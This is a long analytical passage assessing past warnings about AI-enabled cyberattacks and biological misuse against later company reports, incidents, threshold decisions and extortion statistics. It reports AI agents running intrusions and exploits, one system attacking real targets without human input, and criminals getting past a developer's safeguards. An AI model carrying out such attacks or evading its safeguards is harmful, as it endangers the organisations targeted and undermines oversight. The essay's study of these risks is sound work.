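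In February 2026, Google wrote that it had "not yet observed" state-backed hacking or influence groups achieving "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Three months earlier, Anthropic had called the Chinese campaign a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. The two companies may have seen different attackers or disagreed about what counts as fundamental. Google's standard had also changed since January 2025, when it was looking for *novel* capabilities. A group could develop something new without altering the threat landscape, so the later "not yet" was much harder to prove wrong.

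| Date of report | Google's finding |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Productivity gains, no novel capabilities yet |
| November 2025 | AI-enabled malware in active operations |
| February 2026 | No breakthrough by state-backed groups yet |
| May 2026 | "Industrial-scale" use, and an attack tool for an unknown flaw that AI had probably helped develop |
| September 2026 | A criminal campaign planned, built and run with AI agents in under six hours |
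| November 2026 | AI exploiting already patched flaws with no human input |

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group's zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw the software's developers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed case of a working zero-day exploit developed with AI. Google was a little more careful, saying it had high confidence that AI had helped, partly because the code had telltale signs such as an invented severity score.

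The criminals planned to use the exploit widely, but apparently never did. Google writes in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" the attack. According to SiliconANGLE, the report also found that the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with using the exploit. If the attack had failed without Google noticing, outsiders would have seen another year in which the danger seemed not to have arrived.

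ITPro reported that by September, Google's researchers were willing to assume that all attackers used AI in some way. How much of the work AI did therefore matters more than whether a criminal used it. In a six-hour campaign, one financially motivated attacker harvested login details on a large scale using a chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. Google compared the campaign's speed and scale with those of much larger groups.

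The November finding, reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), was that one AI system had attacked real targets without human input. It used flaws that already had fixes, so organisations that had installed the updates were safe from those exploits. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) added that both state-backed and criminal groups were adopting systems of several cooperating agents to speed up intrusions.

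Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced this finding, also promotes Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini against such attacks. The finding is still significant because the system attacked without the human approval that remained in Anthropic's 2025 cases. But one system attacking patched flaws is weak evidence that an era of autonomous attacks has arrived.

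### Finding flaws before and after Mythos

Defenders and attackers both look for unknown software flaws, and most of the early public evidence that AI can find them came from defenders. In November 2024 Google announced the first real-world discovery by Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding software flaws. The flaw was in SQLite, a widely used database whose developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, one that attackers already knew about and were close to using. In August Google released a list of the agent's first 20 discoveries in open-source software. Human experts checked each one before Google reported it, but the agent had found and reproduced the flaws by itself.

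The same month, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, announced the results of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems to find and fix flaws without human help, and DARPA tested them on 54 million lines of code containing planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

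The contest rewarded defence, but attackers could also use the ability to find flaws, and DARPA arranged for the teams to publish their systems. To break in, an attacker who has found a flaw must still turn it into a reliable exploit, reach a computer that has the flaw, and do both before the owner installs a fix.

Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 18 from DARPA's contest, which covered a limited amount of code in a limited time. Still, the spring 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the NCSC's expectation in January 2024 that human expertise would remain essential for this work.

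Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April. The company said the model was too good at finding flaws and that it needed more time to build safeguards, according to the Financial Times article *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026). Also in April, the UK AI Security Institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete simulated multi-step network intrusions from start to finish without human help.

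Holding the model back was a reasonable precaution, but it also removed a way to test the threat model. If Anthropic had made Mythos Preview generally available and attacks had stayed at their usual level, that would have counted against the threat model. Instead, sceptics and supporters of the restriction can each explain why no wave of attacks followed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models between December 2025 and August 2026, and it credited safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. Effective safeguards would explain this finding, but so would attackers being content with the weaker models they already had.

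Despite one company's restriction, the skill soon became available elsewhere. In August 2026, according to Wilson, American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade in PHP, a programming language used by 70 percent of websites.

The surge in discovered flaws has already done some damage, because organisations now find flaws faster than their systems can absorb the fixes. US officials blamed rushed software updates for outages in November that blocked Microsoft email in 70 countries and grounded all US air traffic. The outages fit predictions of large disruption from AI and software flaws, but they don't support warnings about misuse, because nobody was attacking.

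### When the companies raised their ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI defines a High model as one that removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. As with biology, OpenAI did so as a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

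OpenAI had signaled the decision in December 2025, when it wrote that its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. It said it would plan as though each new model might reach High.

| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the early alert for help with cyberattacks, below the critical level |
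| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model treated as High |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview restricted |
| 6 August 2026 | OpenAI | Two models treated as High go to ChatGPT users, including those who pay nothing |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra rated Critical |

Anthropic is harder to place on this scale because its 2025 safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking. Shortly before its November report, it had argued that cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point", citing tests in which the relevant abilities had doubled in six months. That claim was about how useful the abilities were and how fast they were growing, not how dangerous they were. Anthropic first withheld a model over its hacking ability when it restricted Mythos in April 2026, so that is the best date to use for the company.

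Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, while OpenAI in August began replacing the everyday model in ChatGPT with models it treated as High in cybersecurity, with safeguards. The two cases are not equivalent, because High covers a wide range of capability and Mythos Preview may have been well above the minimum. Still, by late summer, anyone with a free ChatGPT account could use a model that OpenAI could not rule out as dangerous for hacking. Whether that leads to harm now depends heavily on the safeguards.

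The Chinese group ran its campaign in September 2025, five months before OpenAI treated a model as High for hacking. The attackers evidently didn't need a model that met OpenAI's definition, because they combined a weaker one with good software and human supervision. Dating the start of serious misuse by threshold decisions alone would therefore place it too late. The order was different in biology, where OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025, seven months before it did so for hacking, yet nobody has documented an AI-enabled biological attack.

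Part of the reason is that a hacker can test an AI-written program within seconds and ask for another if it fails, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that a culture has died. Hackers also need no special materials, and many people already make a living from cybercrime.

### Extortion counts

If AI had made attacks much easier, one would expect more of them. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals steal data to sell or hold to ransom. Its head of security research, Charl van der Walt, gave Wilson figures that start well before ChatGPT's release.

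| Period | Extortion incidents | Active groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 1,500 | 33 |
| 2025 | 7,100 | 114 |
| January–September 2026 | 7,500 | Not given |

The first nine months of 2026 had more incidents than all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 10,000, 41 percent more than in 2025. But the count grew by an average of 36 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, and the same growth would have produced about 9,700 incidents in 2026. A busy autumn or better tracking could easily account for the 3 percent difference.

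The comparison is imperfect because criminals had chatbots for the last three of those earlier years, so AI may have contributed to the old trend too. Van der Walt's team attributes the long rise to other causes, including the spread of digital systems, more professional criminals and cryptocurrencies that make ransoms easier to collect. Most of the increase came from new groups. The number of groups more than tripled, while incidents per group rose only from about 45 to 62 a year. Incidents per group should have risen more if AI mainly helped existing criminals work faster. AI may instead have brought in newcomers, but the totals alone can't distinguish them from newcomers attracted by the money.

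Orange also found that none of the 7,500 incidents in 2026 were automated attacks run by AI, although some of the criminals may have used AI tools. Anthropic described AI agents doing nearly all the work in thefts by extortionists during the same period. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings can be true, because people still set the targets in Anthropic's cases, so those thefts might not count as attacks "run by AI". Orange may also have missed some cases, since investigators often have only the stolen data and the ransom demand to go on, while Anthropic can read what the attacker typed. But Orange would have to have missed a great many for AI to account for much of the total. The 17 organisations in Anthropic's August 2025 case equal about a quarter of one percent of that year's incidents.

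Orange sells security services and would profit from alarm about AI, which makes its finding more credible than the same finding from a company with nothing to sell. Anthropic and Google, by contrast, sell AI for defence, so they have reason to describe AI attacks as advanced, although Anthropic also had to admit that criminals were getting past its safeguards.

### Has the danger arrived?

Some experts think the danger has already arrived and that attention to the most extreme scenarios hides it. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told Wilson that the situation was "not as bad as people want to imagine" but "worse than most people realise". He is concerned that states and criminals already use AI to strengthen their attacks faster than organisations can prepare. The documented cases support him on capability. Within about fifteen months, public reports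 went from describing one criminal who directed Claude against 17 organisations to describing a system that attacked real targets without any human input.

Others think most attackers have little use for such systems. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 and had been involved in cybercrime, said hackers mostly use AI for phishing. "Most attackers don't get points for style," he told Wilson, and they won't spend money on unknown flaws when phishing gets them in for free. By this account, the ability to find such flaws, which led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, matters little to ordinary criminals while phishing still works.

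Hutchins made an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects are saving their best exploits for later. "We don't really see what they have, only what they use," he said. This part of his view is hard to test, because a year in which these states use few exploits is equally consistent with a large stockpile and with none. His suspicion is still reasonable, since using an exploit gives defenders a chance to find and fix the flaw.

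Lee and Hutchins are mostly describing different attackers. Lee is right that, in serious intrusions, AI now does work that only skilled teams could do in 2023, and Hutchins is probably right that the typical criminal does not yet need AI for that work. Attackers have now carried out intrusions in which AI did most of the work, so the not-yet explanation no longer applies to those. Slow adoption and the continued success of older methods now explain the lack of a sharp rise in overall cybercrime better than missing capability does.

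Safeguards may also have helped hold attackers back, and open-weight models offer a way to check. The British government estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. Mythos was restricted in April, so an open model of similar skill would have appeared between August and November 2026. Orange's figures stop in September, so they cover at most the first weeks of that period. If safeguards held attackers back, Orange's count should climb clearly above its old trend during 2027.

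## The warnings and the outcomes compared by date

The table below pairs each of nine warnings from 2022 to 2024 with the first later event that resembled what it described. A match does not prove that a warning was right. Some of the events are threshold decisions that companies made as a precaution, and one event fits its warning only partly.

| Warning | Horizon | Type of claim | "Not yet" said in advance? | First matching decision or incident | Gap in months | Verdict |
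|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic molecules, March 2022 | None, danger already present | Capability | No | None | None | Design work shown at the time, use by an attacker untested |
| Check Point, January 2023 | "Only a matter of time" | Capability and use | Yes | Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | 32 | Cannot be scored |
| BlackBerry's survey, January 2023 | One year | Harm of no stated size | No | Ransomware in Hangzhou, November 2023 | 10 | Right, but easy to meet |
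| MIT classroom exercise, June 2023 | None | Capability, if a suitable virus becomes known | Yes | None | None | Cannot be scored |
| Amodei, 25 July 2023 | Two to three years | Capability, if guardrails are missing | Yes | ASL-3 decision, May 2025 | 22 | On time by company decisions, unproven by its own wording |
| Bengio, 25 July 2023 | None, already possible | Capability | No | ASL-3 decision, May 2025 | 22 | Wrong when made |
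| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | None | Capability of open models | Yes | Open models level with Claude Opus 4, July 2025 to March 2026 | 21–29 | Cannot be scored |
| UK government analysts, October 2023 | To 2025 | Capability, judged unlikely | Yes | Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 (partial match) | 23 | Right |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Two years | Harm of no stated size | For advanced uses only | Data extortion potentially affecting at least 17 organisations, August 2025 | 19 | Almost certainly right, but hard to get wrong |

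Only BlackBerry's respondents and the NCSC gave a date for harm, so the verdicts on the other seven warnings are about capability. None of the nine predicted a mass-casualty attack by a given year, so the lack of one in 2023 and 2024 does not prove any of them wrong.

Five of the warnings included a clear "not yet" from the start, but they also needed a date to be scored. Of those five, only Amodei's and the British analysts' had one.

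### The Senate testimony in full

Amodei's window ran from 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026. Anthropic's ASL-3 decision came just under 22 months after the hearing, and OpenAI's High classification came just under 24 months after it, eight days before the window opened. Google DeepMind's early alert followed on 1 August, a week into the window. If these decisions mark the arrival of the capability, the forecast was not a false alarm. It was roughly on time, and expected the danger slightly later than it came.

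But Amodei had forecast that AI would be able to fill in "all the missing pieces", a stronger claim than that a company could not rule out a model's danger. Active Site's laboratory trial is evidence against AI having reached that point by the summer of 2025. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August, so only its last four weeks fell inside the forecast window. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* notes that participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. For most of the eight weeks, they used models from before the window opened.

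The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker would, because Active Site had simplified the DNA work and split the process into tasks that nobody had to join together. Even so, AI did not raise the share of people who completed the core tasks.

The later reanalysis strengthens the evidence that the capability had not arrived by mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the trial's failures to a "purely computational" step on which the models had often given bad advice. This finding makes it difficult to defend the forecast on the grounds that Amodei was talking about knowledge while the trial tested hands-on skill.

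The trial ended eleven months before the deadline in Amodei's warning. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes seen in the trial, and one of these models may have fit his description before the deadline, but nobody has published a trial that would settle whether one did.

Amodei's warning applied to a world without guardrails, and leading developers did add them. But Active Site's participants used models without the separate safety filters, which is fairly close to the situation he described. His further claim, that many more people could gain the ability to mount an attack, is harder to check because the guardrails may have prevented it.

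He never gave a date for an attack, even in the blunter spoken version of his warning that Fox News quoted, so the absence of an attack by July 2026 doesn't count as a failed prediction.

### How the verdict changes with the event

The score depends heavily on which event counts as the arrival of the capability.

| Event taken as the arrival | Date | Months after the hearing | Verdict on Amodei's forecast |
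|---|---|---|---|
| A model outscores virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | December 2024 | 16–17 | Capability came sooner than forecast |
| OpenAI's o3 beats 94% of virologists on such questions | April 2025 | About 21 | Sooner than forecast |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 decision | 22 May 2025 | Just under 22 | On time, or slightly sooner |
| OpenAI's High classification | 17 July 2025 | Just under 24 | On time |
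| Google DeepMind's early alert | 1 August 2025 | Just over 24 | On time |
| OpenAI reports that two models pass three of its four tests of laboratory knowledge | August 2026 | Just over 36 | Slightly late |
| Novices with AI clearly do better at the bench | Not seen by December 2026 | More than 40 | Still open |

The test scores are the weakest candidates, because Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 with ordinary protections despite its high score on written questions. The 94 percent figure METR reports is still impressive, since it compares o3 with experts answering questions in their own specialities.

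The best choice among the other events depends on what the score is for. A senator in 2023 needed to know how soon to act, and the threshold decisions are probably the most useful measure of that, because they show when companies could no longer rule out the danger. The bench result is a better test of whether Amodei judged the technology correctly, because it is closer to what he said. Even a trial run in 2027 could settle that question if it used models that existed by July 2026.

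How well the sceptics did depends on the same choice. ITIF dismissed Amodei's warning on 30 April 2024, less than thirteen months before the ASL-3 decision. ITIF was wrong to dismiss it if that decision counts as the capability's arrival, but nothing has yet contradicted ITIF if only success in the laboratory counts.

### An undated warning, a present-tense one and a British judgement

The warning that Gopal and colleagues gave about future open models cannot be scored. Such models caught up with Claude Opus 4 within 29 months, but a gap of five months or fifteen years would have fitted the warning equally well. Their threshold, the point at which open release does more harm than good, is also partly a matter of values, since two people could agree on everything an open model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its dangers.

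Bengio's claim is easier to judge because it was about the present. His example, GPT-4's advice on designing pandemic-grade pathogens, was wrong at the time because it overstated what the classroom exercise had found. His broader claim that people could already misuse the systems of the day is vague enough to be true of some kind of misuse, but there was little evidence for it as a warning about pandemics.

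The ASL-3 decision 22 months later does not make Bengio's claim correct, because he said the danger already existed. Amodei described much the same danger at the same hearing, and his warning is matched to the same event, but it gets a different verdict because he put the danger in the future.

British analysts made the most accurate of these forecasts in October 2023, when they wrote that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The Chinese espionage campaign began to come to light just under 23 months later, but people still chose its targets and approved the important steps. AI systems completed simulated network intrusions unaided in April 2026, after about 30 months, and Google reported a real attack without human input that November, after about 37. No event that fully matches the analysts' description happened within the forecast period, whether that period ended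 in January, April or December 2025. The verdict on their forecast is the same whichever event is used, unlike the verdict on Amodei's. The analysts still deserve only modest credit, because "unlikely" on the British scale meant there was about a 25 to 35 percent chance they would be wrong.

In January 2024 the NCSC expected that AI would give less-skilled attackers no help in moving through a network before 24 January 2026. Anthropic has since described a hacktivist and several individual criminals running campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have needed many skilled operators. Those cases date from December 2025 to August 2026, so the NCSC's judgement may have held for the whole forecast period and failed soon afterwards.

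### Why hacking is easier to score than biology

Cyberattacks are common enough that real incidents can quickly show when a test was misleading. In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below High for cybersecurity, partly because of an exercise in a simulated network like that of a small online retailer. None of the models OpenAI tested could complete the attack alone or with a rough plan, and three completed it only when they also had part of the solution. About two months later, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign, which broke into some real networks.

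The attack did not prove OpenAI's result wrong, because the attackers used another company's model, had built software to direct it, and stepped in at the important moments. But by November it was clear that concluding from the exercise that AI was not yet useful for serious intrusions would have been a mistake.

Biology has no comparable set of incidents. The closest is Anthropic's five cases of scientists using Claude, but the scientists' intent is much less clear than that of someone who sends a ransom demand. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the scientists' publications, their funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

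People judge the biological warnings by proxies such as benchmarks, which become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical method to estimate how hard each test question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Many tasks no longer tell models apart. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks", but that relevance still needs to be tested with evidence from laboratories or actual misuse.

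Even a good laboratory trial changes opinion about harm only a little. Before Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results of Active Site's trial, the middle half of the group put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. So even if a much better trial result confirmed a warning about capability, forecasters would still not know very precisely how likely an attack is.

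In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens reported, national security experts said AI's chief threat was making it easier for less-skilled people and states to get started. They worried most about biology that could cause a pandemic. Amodei had a similar fear in 2023. The largest bench trial found no significant benefit for less-skilled people. In cybersecurity, the experts could have used three years of incidents to judge whether such a fear was justified.

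Developers can learn from a failed rocket test almost as fast as from a failed program, so the difference is not simply between digital and physical weapons. In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. A table of warnings misses this case, because none of the nine warnings was about conventional weapons. Amodei had listed cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology as the fields where he feared large-scale misuse.

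### Warners who score themselves

Anthropic's chief executive made the Senate forecast, and Anthropic made the first threshold decision that supports it. OpenAI likewise forecast in June 2025 that upcoming models would reach its High level for biology, then treated one of its own models as High in July. A forecaster who can also declare the forecast fulfilled should get less credit than one whose forecast is judged by someone else, even if both are honest.

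The dates of such decisions also depend on when companies launch their products. Anthropic had chosen the stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in advance, so a launch in March instead of May would have shortened the gap after Amodei's testimony to about 20 months, even if the model's abilities had been the same.

Active Site's trial is more independent, though not completely. One of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also had a representative on the advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design. Active Site registered its main outcome before the work began, and an independent statistician assigned people to the two groups. The result went against what a company defending a warning would have wanted, which is some reassurance that the money did not influence it.

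Amodei told the senators in 2023 that it would be natural for "third parties and government to take a lead" in testing for such dangers. Outside groups such as SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute now test leading models, but the companies still make the threshold decisions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, pointed out in September 2026 that no US policy requires developers to have their models evaluated for biological risks to national security. Gounder adds that no law required Anthropic to publish its five cases. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models itself, possibly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If such a body tested every leading model on a fixed schedule, the date a capability arrived would depend much less on when a company chose to launch a product.

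## How “not yet” can make a warning impossible to refute

Forecasters outside AI companies also judge their own warnings kindly. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied specialists in world politics after the deadlines for their forecasts had passed. Some who had been wrong said the event would still happen, which is the "not yet" explanation applied to politics.

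### Experts whose forecasts failed

In the second study in that paper, Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political events over the next five years. In 1988, for example, some specialists predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian. Once the outcomes were clear, he asked the experts to rate how sound their reading of the basic political forces had been, on a scale that went up to 9.

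Experts' average confidence in the thinking behind their forecasts ranged, depending on the subject, from 6.5 to 7.6 when the forecasts had come true and from 6.3 to 7.1 when they had failed. A failed forecast had therefore barely reduced their confidence.

One common defence was that the forecast had been almost right. Experts who had expected a harsher Soviet regime pointed to the hardliners' coup of 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa said it would have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Another defence was that the predicted outcome had not happened yet but eventually would, so hardline communists might still prevail in Moscow.

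Tetlock took these defences seriously because any of them can be correct. The coup, for example, might have succeeded. But the experts who had been right credited their own judgement, even though some of them must have been lucky too if luck decides close cases. In a 1999 paper, Tetlock reported that experts who had been more confident at the start were more likely to defend a failed forecast. Those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their confidence, while the others lowered theirs.

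### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was talking about fears of human extinction, but one example critics cite, OpenAI's language model GPT-2, involved fears of misuse.

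In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news. It then released larger versions in stages. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the full model came out that November, after the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent.

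OpenAI later described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected to this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage said that OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company. He feared that OpenAI was now setting a burden of proof that would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could act.

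Brundage is right that a delay of nine months can be sensible even if the danger never appears. But his argument defends only the decision to delay, not any prediction that GPT-2 would cause serious harm. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. The capability existed and nobody could restrict it any longer, so neither "not yet" nor safeguards can explain why GPT-2 caused no disaster.

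Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the essay Willison quotes that risks forecast from a good understanding of the technology "will happen at some point". He admitted that he and others had "a poor record" of predicting when they would happen, at what scale and how severely, and he called this a big problem for anyone using such forecasts to justify policy now. Clark was more candid than most of Tetlock's experts, but no period without the predicted harm, however long, could count against a forecast that it will happen "at some point".

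### Moving the date, the threshold or the claim

Clark moved the date openly, but forecasters can also move it without saying so. If they keep moving it, the forecast never reaches its deadline. Amodei may have moved his date without saying so in June 2026, shortly before the deadline of his Senate forecast, when he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity.

Redefining the threshold has a similar effect. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the promise was gone when the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, under which the levels describe sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its current policy defines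 the capabilities that would require ASL-4.

The company has a point, but its original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and the new policy did not include these. Without tests chosen in advance, a developer can look at a model's results before deciding what they mean. There is no evidence that Anthropic made the change so that it could do this, and it disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy.

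A third move is to predict harm and then offer a capability as proof. The Decoder contrasts GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026, and writes that "this time there's real evidence on the table". Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Claude model had produced only two in several hundred attempts. It also found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. These impressive results support Anthropic's claim about what the model can do, but the verdict on GPT-2 rested on whether anyone had come to harm. By that standard, Mythos Preview had no more of a record of harm in April 2026 than GPT-2 had in February 2019.

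Finally, people can credit safeguards for a quiet period without showing that the safeguards caused it. Anthropic credited its safeguards for the lack of malicious cyber activity on its Mythos and Fable models, but didn't show that anyone would otherwise have used the models for an attack. Prevention does sometimes deserve the credit. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* noted that when people heed a correct warning and prevent a disaster, others can unfairly conclude that the warning was false.

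The evidence was better for the millennium bug, because engineers knew what would have gone wrong without their work. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to January 2000, watch the software fail and then repair it. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent is to test a model with its safeguards removed. This shows what the safeguards block, but not how many people would have tried to use the model for harm.

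### The sceptic's “not yet”

Sceptics make a similar move when they call each new capability not yet dangerous. Amodei accused the critics of 2023 of this, and in about a year Google went from saying "not yet" about novel capabilities to saying it about breakthrough ones. Each "not yet" may have been true at the time, but sceptics who never say which capability would be dangerous can't be proved wrong, just like people who issue warnings without a date.

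The reaction to Mythos Preview followed this pattern. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport argued that finding flaws was not a new capability, since Anthropic had reported more than 500 serious ones found with Claude Opus 4.6. He added that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on a standard cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6. He was right about finding flaws, but the rise from two working exploits to 181 is much harder to describe as a continuation of what earlier models could do.

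Others suspected a sales pitch. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf, but added that the company was also trying to sell shares. That financial motive is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Mythos with added guardrails. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus reminded readers that he had told them not to panic and observed that "the world has not ended". His advice was sound, but the two quiet months provide almost no evidence about the danger of releasing the model, because Anthropic had kept it from the public throughout.

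In an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander explains why a run of unfulfilled warnings may prove little. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 and 500 milligrams. By then the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that if something will happen eventually, saying it may happen *now* does not count as a failed prediction.

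He is right about the doctor, but the patient's survival should still lower the doctor's confidence a little. Suppose the doctor is at first 90 percent sure that the drug becomes lethal at some dose below 1,000 milligrams, and thinks every dose in that range is equally likely to be the limit.

| Largest dose survived | Belief that the drug is lethal below 1,000 mg | Chance that another 100 mg crosses the limit |
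|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% |
| 500 mg | 82% | 16% |
| 900 mg | 47% | 47% |

The patient is right that the doctor's theory looks weaker after each safe dose, even though each further step is more dangerous than the last, as the doctor says. Both points hold only because the doctor named an upper limit for the lethal dose. If the lethal dose could be any size, the doctor could repeat the same warning forever.

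### What three quiet years are worth

Years without a catastrophe can test a threat model in the same way, but how strongly they count against it depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe it implies. Suppose someone is 50 percent sure of a threat model that implies a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in each year after the capability arrives. Assume for simplicity that no catastrophe will happen if the threat model is wrong.

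Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with the threat model correct in 500 of them. After three years, 244 of those 500 have had a catastrophe and 256 have not. None of the other 500 has had one. Someone who has seen three years without a catastrophe must be in one of the remaining 756 worlds, and the threat model is correct in 256 of them, or about 34 percent.

If the threat model implies only a 1 percent yearly chance, 485 of its 500 worlds are still quiet after three years, and belief falls only to about 49 percent. Lowering belief from 50 percent to 5 percent would take about 13 quiet years if the yearly chance were 20 percent, and nearly 300 years if it were 1 percent.

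This assumes that the capability existed during those years. If it did not, we would expect the same quiet under both possibilities, and belief stays at 50 percent. The result therefore depends on the starting date. The table applies the calculation to biological misuse, using arrival dates for the capability that people have claimed or could claim.

| Capability taken to have arrived | Quiet years by December 2026 | Belief if the yearly chance is 20% | Belief if the yearly chance is 1% |
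|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, when Bengio called misuse already possible | 3.4 | 32% | 49.1% |
| December 2024, when a model outscored virologists on a written test | 2.0 | 39% | 49.5% |
| May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 decision | 1.5 | 42% | 49.6% |
| August 2026, when two OpenAI models passed three of four tests of laboratory knowledge | 0.3 | 48% | 49.9% |
| Not yet | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Someone who wants to discredit the threat model will prefer the first row, and someone who wants to protect it will prefer the last, but each has to stick to one date. Anyone who cites the ASL-3 decision to show that Amodei's forecast came true on time also has to count the eighteen months without attacks since then as evidence against the threat model. A sceptic who says that no model has the capability yet cannot also use the lack of attacks as evidence that the capability would be harmless.

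Safeguards can also delay the starting date. If the threat model applies only to people with unrestricted access, the count should begin when open-weight models reached the dangerous level, which would be later than any date based on closed models.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a related complaint about the theory that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argued that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future systems but none that can be tested on earlier ones. They have a stake in the argument, because critics accuse the company they run of hastening that outcome, but the principle is sound. It is less damaging to warnings about misuse, which do imply something testable about earlier systems. If AI will one day guide beginners through dangerous laboratory work, earlier systems should be able to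 help them with harmless work of the same kind, and researchers can measure that without waiting for an attack.

### A realistic yearly chance

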